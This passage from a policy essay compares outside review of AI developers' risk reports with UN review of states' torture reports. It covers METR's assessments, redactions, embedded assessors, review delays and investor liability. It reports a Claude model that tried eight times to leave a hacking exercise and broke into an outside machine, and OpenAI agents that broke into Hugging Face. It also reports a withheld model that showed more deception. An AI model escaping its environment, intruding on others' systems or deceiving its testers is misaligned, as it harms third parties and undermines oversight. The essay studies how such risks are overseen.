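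Anthropic's right to block the whole document could have influenced METR's review even if Anthropic never used it. METR staff knew about this right while they were writing, and outsiders cannot tell whether they softened any wording in advance. METR reports that publication review did not change its conclusions, and it intends to move towards agreements that allow redactions but no general veto.

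The edit that OpenAI requested removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR had included it when discussing how OpenAI responded to its request for clear criteria, and it was relevant to whether advice changes a report. Because OpenAI regards drafts as confidential, readers can't make the comparison themselves, and no outsider except the reviewer can tell what the review achieved. Anthropic, by contrast, allowed METR to list every issue it had dropped after the March revision.

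### When deeper access meets heavier redaction

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up AI research. This was METR's own investigation, not a review of a self-report. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

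In May, METR warned Anthropic that AI might greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. By autumn, METR had evidence that this was happening. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the study that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. An outsider with only published documents could hardly have established this, which is the strongest argument for giving reviewers internal access.

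But readers can't check much of METR's review. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold anything that could help competitors. METR concedes in its statement, which uncutnews.ch republished in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should for a question this important. METR did list the important kinds of evidence and whether it could discuss them, so readers know where the gaps are.

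This is a dilemma because publishing details about how a company trains its models could help rivals build more powerful ones, which might increase the danger the reviewers are worried about. The earlier reviews involved less of this material, and in March METR agreed that all five of Anthropic's redactions covered information whose release would have harmed the company somewhat without telling the public much. One way to ease the problem would be to let a second group of experts, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, read the unredacted study and state whether they agree with METR.

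### Embedded assessors

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*, under which six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR agreed the terms of its October review before this announcement, so that review is not a test of the new arrangement.

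OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms remove the general veto, which was the most obvious weakness of the earlier reviews. People who work in a company for months should also find it easier to notice changes in practice that a reader of reports would miss, such as whether a new safeguard is in use. Creamer and Simmons thought regular contact would make elite socialisation work, but the influence could run in either direction. Assessors who spend months among a developer's staff may come to see its problems as the staff do.

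The outside assessors of Anthropic and OpenAI have less independence and power than bank examiners. A bank can't choose its examiners, limit their questions or dismiss them, and the agency that employs them can impose penalties. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, chose their assessors and agreed the terms with them, and no law requires either company to continue. Anthropic's safety policy doesn't firmly require outside review either. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that version 3 provides for a risk report every three to six months but commits Anthropic only to "work towards" comprehensive public review of those reports.

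Outside reviewers can also ask their own questions instead of responding to a developer's document. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Using the same assessment for several developers makes it harder for one of them to choose only the questions it can answer well, though each company still had to agree to take part.

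### Who pays, and who knows whom

METR relies on donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. This avoids the most direct conflict of interest in the Gujarat trial, where factories paid their own auditors. But METR lacks the other protections that trial tested, since nobody assigns it to developers at random or repeats a sample of its checks. It also needs continued access to do its work, a soft pressure that Rif Saurous of METR described to California's senators.

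Some critics object to personal ties. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, published a hostile article, *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), after Anthropic asked METR to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. The article notes that METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, who once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and worked with him at OpenAI. It also notes that Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky was one of the four writers of the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025.

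Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and they don't show that METR's findings were wrong. METR's reviews became more critical over time, which one would not expect if it were favouring Anthropic. But the two organisations could share assumptions without either noticing. METR's agreement with Anthropic's overall rating would be more reassuring if a group with different funding and background had independently reached the same rating.

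Competition also puts pressure on developers. After the White House's September 2026 accord on superintelligence, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin included this remark in a list of nine criticisms of the company, and that Amodei conceded it could have been handled better. Amodei also defended the reasoning, arguing that a careful company has more influence over the industry if its models are among the best. He gave examples of costly restraint, such as withholding a powerful model from general release for several months until its safeguards against cyberattacks were stronger.

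A company that believes it must stay ahead for safety's sake has a principled as well as a commercial reason to reject advice that would slow it down. METR's published recommendations to Anthropic have not included delaying or withdrawing a model, so these reviews have not tested how Anthropic would respond to such advice. The finding that AI research has accelerated may come closer to such a test. If Anthropic keeps to its timetable, it will publish its next risk report by February 2027, and it will have to decide there whether it agrees with Cotra that it has crossed its own threshold.

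## How developers' reports differ from states' reports

The best statistics on repeated self-reports and non-binding advice are about governments that report to UN committees. AI developers report on a different kind of subject, to different readers, and far more often. Some of these differences should make reporting and review more effective for companies than for governments, and others less effective.

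| | States under the torture convention | Frontier developers | Effect on reporting and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The acts of many officials | A system that outsiders can test, and the staff who handle it | Helps, if reviewers have access |
| Standard | Fixed by the treaty | Largely set by the developer | Hinders |
| Secrecy | Reports and advice are public | California's internal-use summaries are confidential | Hinders |
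| Audience | Voters, courts, legislatures, campaigners | Staff, investors, lawmakers, customers | Mixed |
| Pace | A report every four years | A summary every three months by default in California | More contact, but advice dates quickly |
| Numbers | More than 150 | A handful | Makes any effect much harder to measure |
| Sanctions | Almost none | Fines, lawsuits, loss of a market | Helps |
| Rivals | Ending torture rarely helps a competitor | A delay can | Hinders |

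### A subject that outsiders can test

The Committee Against Torture can't observe interrogations, so it has to weigh conflicting accounts of what happened in a police station. A lack of recorded abuse in the capital also shows little about the provinces. But a reviewer with access to an AI model can give it the same task a thousand times, and the results apply to every copy that runs with the same settings and safeguards.

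Testing matters because a developer may not know what its own systems have done. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes a hacking exercise in January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its intended target, tried eight times to leave the exercise and then broke into an outside organisation's machine. The model had internet access only because someone had set up the test environment wrongly. Anthropic published two reports on the risks of Opus 4.6 in February, apparently unaware of the attack, and disclosed it only in September. When police torture someone, at least the officer and the victim know about it, whereas it seems that nobody at Anthropic knew about this attack for about eight months.

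Anthropic then put the same questions to the model many times, which no police inquiry can do. In 79% of its answers, the model described the machine as a target built for the exercise, and in the other 21% as a real machine that was still part of the exercise. These answers are clues to why the attack happened, though a model's later account may not match what drove its behaviour.

Anthropic also disclosed in August that a filter for chemical and biological questions had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reviewer can correct honest mistakes like these more easily than a government's lies, so this difference favours review of developers.

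The advantage depends on outsiders' access to the models. METR ran no tests for its October review of Anthropic's misalignment section and relied only on the company's internal report, according to Jurkovic and colleagues. Outsiders may also never use the most capable models. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In March, METR was somewhat reassured by weeks of uneventful public use of Opus 4.6, but an unreleased model provides no such evidence.

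A risk report also covers the developer's practices, such as whether it monitors its agents and protects the model from theft. A reviewer can't verify these by testing the model, so they have to compare documents with interviews, much as a UN committee does.

Committees have a firmer standard to apply than reviewers of developers' reports do. The convention has contained the same definition of torture since 1984, and a government can't rewrite it before its next report. Anthropic, by contrast, updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports. It may have had good reasons, since a threshold can turn out to be badly drawn. But if a developer changes the threshold and the rating together, a reader can't tell whether the risk has changed unless the reviewer also assesses the new model against the old threshold.

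### Summaries that outsiders cannot answer

The foundation in Ecuador was able to contradict its government's account of detention because the government's report was public. But outsiders can't read the summaries of internal-use risk that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services. Many of a developer's own engineers may not know what is in them either, so an engineer who witnessed a failure might have no way of noticing that a summary left it out.

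Secrecy can make a developer more candid. In the worked example of the faulty filter, admitting the flaw cost $40 million because customers found out, whereas a confidential admission might cost almost nothing. But secrecy can also reduce the pressure to fix the flaw. INPO's private criticism of nuclear plants seems to change practice, but rival chief executives and an insurer hear it. SB 53's summaries go to the Office, which has no duty even to reply, so a developer that admits a flaw avoids much of the financial loss but also faces much less pressure to fix it.

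The Office could restore some of that pressure without publishing any technical details by listing which summaries it had received and how many of its questions were still unanswered. Journalists and legislators could then follow up on what was missing.

Published reviews have a milder form of the same problem. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Redacting ambiguous evidence does more damage because other experts might have interpreted it differently. But METR described the gaps, so outsiders know that something is missing, which they might not know about a confidential summary.

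### Who could press a developer to improve

Voters can remove a government, but customers have less power over a developer and don't always want more caution. In a reply to critics that Mowshowitz reproduces, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's biology filters block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive. If customers leave for that reason, the developer loses business because of a safeguard.

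Insurers could charge careless developers more, but they would need evidence that SB 53 keeps confidential, unless the developer chose to share it.

Company boards might perform some of the functions of a legislature. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, can request an outside review of a risk report. The Trust had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and METR reviewed that report by agreement with Anthropic.

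Lawmakers have more power and have lately paid more attention. In June 2026 Anthropic's model Fable came off the market amid a dispute with the Trump administration over a reported *jailbreak*, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Members of both parties then asked for more information, and Representative Josh Gottheimer began preparing a bill to require testing of frontier models, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Jasmine Sun and Nathan Lambert describe how the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a letter from AI company staff and the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation brought AI safety to a mass audience over the summer.

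So the public can pay attention to AI developers at least as readily as Latin American newspapers did to the torture committee. But the committee's reviews prompted the newspaper coverage, while incidents and resignations prompted most of the interest in AI. Risk reports may still have given people who were already alarmed official material to quote against a company.

### The resignation of David Robinson

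During three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his job as being a conduit between the technical teams and the public. On 3 October 2026 he explained his resignation in an *Atlantic* essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

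Robinson objected mainly to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening its safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures become more serious as models improve. He wanted developers to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

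Robinson also discussed the reports in an interview with Ezra Klein, saying that OpenAI kept publishing warnings while it continued to train and deploy the dangerous models it was warning about, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026). He did not accuse the company of publishing false reports. If he is right, OpenAI's reports could be accurate and still have little effect on what it did.

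Robinson's essay is unusually direct testimony, because few people knew better how the reports were made and what followed from them. But it is one person's view, and he can't know how OpenAI would have behaved if it had published nothing. There is also evidence against his view. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that five days before the essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. A spokesperson said that OpenAI holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving its monitoring and expanding its work with outside evaluators. But Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct".

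The following month OpenAI announced its agreements with four embedded assessors. Robinson's essay may have contributed, as may the Hugging Face break-in, the threat of new laws and Anthropic's similar announcement in October. Robinson thought that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. He told NPR that government could make layers of backup an expectation (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

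### Employees as authors of shadow reports

Campaigners write most shadow reports about states, often after speaking to victims. A developer's worst risks have no victims yet, and when a model does attack someone, as at Hugging Face, the victim sees only the last part of what happened. Outsiders such as the Midas Project and Mowshowitz can compare a company's documents with one another or with its public behaviour, but employees are often the only people who can compare a report with events inside the company.

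Campaigners send a shadow report to a committee that is about to question the government, so officials have to respond to specific points. Robinson instead wrote his essay for a magazine after his last launch, and no review body was due to put his points to OpenAI. Some of them would have made good questions, such as how many safety staff have worked in aviation or nuclear power. A body that invited confidential submissions from staff before each review could ask such questions while those staff still worked at the company and their knowledge was current.

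Employees can also act together, as in July, when hundreds of OpenAI staff signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for regulation to slow AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September that the industry did need to pace itself, but Robinson described work inside the company as still frantic.

Employees who speak out take a risk. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to disparage the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Around the time of Robinson's resignation, it dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage colleagues from contacting a reviewer.

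SB 53 protects only some employees, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards. An engineer who happens to see a failure may therefore have less protection than the person who writes the developer's report. Staff may keep quiet at the companies that treat critics worst, just as local campaigners were reluctant to write about governments that tortured systematically. Reviewers therefore shouldn't take a lack of complaints as a good sign.

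### Reviews that arrive after the next model

A developer on California's default timetable would submit a summary every three months, while a state reports to the Committee Against Torture every four years. If repetition makes review work, as Simmons and Creamer concluded, the faster pace is an advantage, since a developer would complete three cycles in nine months and a state would take 12 years. But each cycle also requires a reply from reviewers, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's two public risk reports in 2026 took most of a quarter to appear.

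Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in early April, during the first of these delays, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Mowshowitz's *AI #165* records that Opus 4.7 followed later that month. During the second delay, Anthropic published safety documentation for Opus 5.5 in late September and continued training models for internal use.

| Anthropic's report | METR's review | Delay | Share of a three-month cycle | New Anthropic models in the meantime |
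|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 8 May, on automated research | 73 days | 80% | Mythos and Opus 4.7 |
| 14 August | 20 October, on misalignment | 67 days | 74% | Opus 5.5 and at least one internal model |
| 14 August | 5 November, on automated research | 83 days | 91% | Opus 5.5 and two internal models |

If a review of a quarterly summary took 73 days, the developer would have 18 days to act on it before the next summary was due, or eight days if the review took 83. Anthropic's reports were 171 days apart, so it had 98 days between METR's May review and its own August report. That is enough time to redesign a staff survey, but perhaps not to build a difficult new test.

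A review of a developer's report can go out of date faster than a review of a state's report. Some UN committees have taken more than a year to respond to a state, but its police force and prisons have usually changed little by then. METR stated in May that its review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not the preview version of Mythos. Amodei has since written that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February. METR's judgement that the risk was very low therefore no longer covered Anthropic's strongest model when METR published it.

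The November review is a sharper example of the problem, because an early warning loses much of its value if outsiders hear of it almost four months later. Anthropic's August report described its models as they stood on 15 July. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published 113 days after that date, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

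Reviewers can work quickly. METR published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 after 29 days. A rating of one model may be out of date within weeks, but advice on how to survey staff or check a monitoring system also applies to the next model. A review body could therefore publish a short opinion on the rating within a month and take longer to prepare advice on methods.

### A handful of developers

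Simmons and Creamer couldn't rule out a selection effect even with 154 states. A study of six developers' quarterly summaries over two years would have 48 documents but only six companies, each with its own management and reasons to change. More reports from the same companies wouldn't rule out a selection effect either.

The small number of companies makes an effect harder to prove, but not less likely. It may also help reviewers, who can get to know each company well. A committee that deals with more than 150 governments has a few hours for each, whereas METR had staff inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. But a reviewer also has few other companies to borrow good ideas from.

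### Power over companies, and companies' power

Governments can stop a company from selling its product, but a state can't be shut down for torturing prisoners, and it joined the convention by choice. In April 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #166*, the White House effectively blocked Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to about 120. A developer that expects such treatment has a strong reason to keep officials satisfied.

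These powers help review only if officials use them in response to what reviewers find. The government was reportedly concerned, among other things, that wider access to Mythos would leave it too little computing capacity. If a developer can lose a market for reasons unrelated to safety, a favourable review protects it less, so it has less reason to earn one.

Companies can also resist. States negotiate the treaties they sign, but a company can try to replace a law that already applies to it. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, has circulated a federal bill that would override significant parts of state law. A developer could also leave California, though this would achieve little if it still wanted customers there.

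Competition probably weakens non-binding advice to developers more than advice to states. A developer that spends two months on a better test may lose customers to a rival that didn't, whereas a government that stops torturing suspects doesn't lose territory to a neighbour that continues. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, Robinson describes OpenAI as sprinting from one launch to the next. Reviewers could reduce the disadvantage by making the same request of every developer at the same time, which is easier if all of them must take part.

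### False statements to investors

Investors in a country's bonds cannot expect to recover money if its government misreports the condition of its prisons, but American securities law lets people who buy shares in a company's public offering sue over a materially false statement in the filing, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic has filed to make such an offering. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they made reasonable checks, so they have their own reasons to ask for the evidence behind the company's statements.

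A judgement such as "the risk is low" is an opinion, which can be honest but wrong. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a filing can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. A developer that told investors its model gave little help with pathogens, without mentioning that the test lasted three days and involved no biologist, might face a credible claim that it misled them. SB 53 is more lenient because it makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

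Investors' losses could also be much larger than SB 53's penalties. Lawfare described OpenAI's expected share listing as worth an estimated $1 trillion. A 1% fall in the value of a company that size would be $10 billion, or 10,000 times the law's maximum penalty for one violation, although investors could recover only part of that loss.

A published review strengthens investors' lawsuits against a company. Once METR has told a company that its monitoring is weaker than it appears, the company can hardly claim later that it had no reason to doubt that monitoring. But these lawsuits compensate investors for lost money rather than the public for the danger it faced. A company can also protect itself by listing every conceivable risk in general terms, which would make its filings less informative without making its models any safer. And shareholders may prefer a fast release to a careful one.

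### The four routes inside a company

*Learning and capacity building* is the most promising route for developers. They have money, but they have overlooked a break-in and a faulty filter, and METR's questions showed that Anthropic had misunderstood its own training. Robinson's account suggests that developers also lack knowledge that other industries could supply. Learning doesn't require publicity, but reviewers can only teach what they know, and Robinson told Klein that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably want what people want.

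*Elite socialisation* should also work well on individuals, because reviewers and developers meet often and respect one another's expertise. Robinson had come to judge OpenAI by the standards of aviation and nuclear power before he left, although it is unknown whether outside reviewers influenced his view. An official who adopts a committee's standards often stays in government, but a safety specialist who does so can resign. The company may then have fewer people who want to follow the reviewers' advice.

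*Domestic mobilisation* can work only if people outside the company know what the reviewers found. It can work for Anthropic's published risk reports, but hardly for California's confidential summaries unless someone leaks them.

*Law development* may affect companies more than states, because courts can order a company to pay. Courts could use reviews as evidence of what a developer knew, and legislators could turn repeated recommendations into legal duties. Chile's Congress did this with the definition of torture, but it took more than seven years. AI developers would release several generations of models in a tenth of that time.

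### Whether the findings on states carry over

The best argument that self-reports and expert review change developers' safety practice is that UN committees review states under worse conditions than experts review developers. The committees have a few hours with each government every four years, cannot test its claims and have almost no power to punish it. If human rights protection still improves a little with each review, then more frequent reviews by experts who can run their own tests, backed by courts and investors, should achieve at least as much with companies. Anthropic's correction of its first risk report is an encouraging example.

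The best argument against expecting the treaty results to hold for AI developers is that a developer's task keeps getting harder. A government knows how to stop beating prisoners, and once it has stopped, the problem doesn't return by itself every few months. But a developer that leaves its safeguards unchanged becomes more dangerous as its models become more capable. Small gains from each review could therefore add up over the years in a prison system but fall further behind the risks at an AI company. The treaty results also depend at least partly on publicity, which California's summaries don't have, and they come from states, which lose little to competitors by complying.

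The argument against is stronger on harm, because it explains how the danger could increase even if practice improved. The argument for is stronger when advice fixes a mistake with little effort or expense, the developer has little to lose, and reviewers can check the result.
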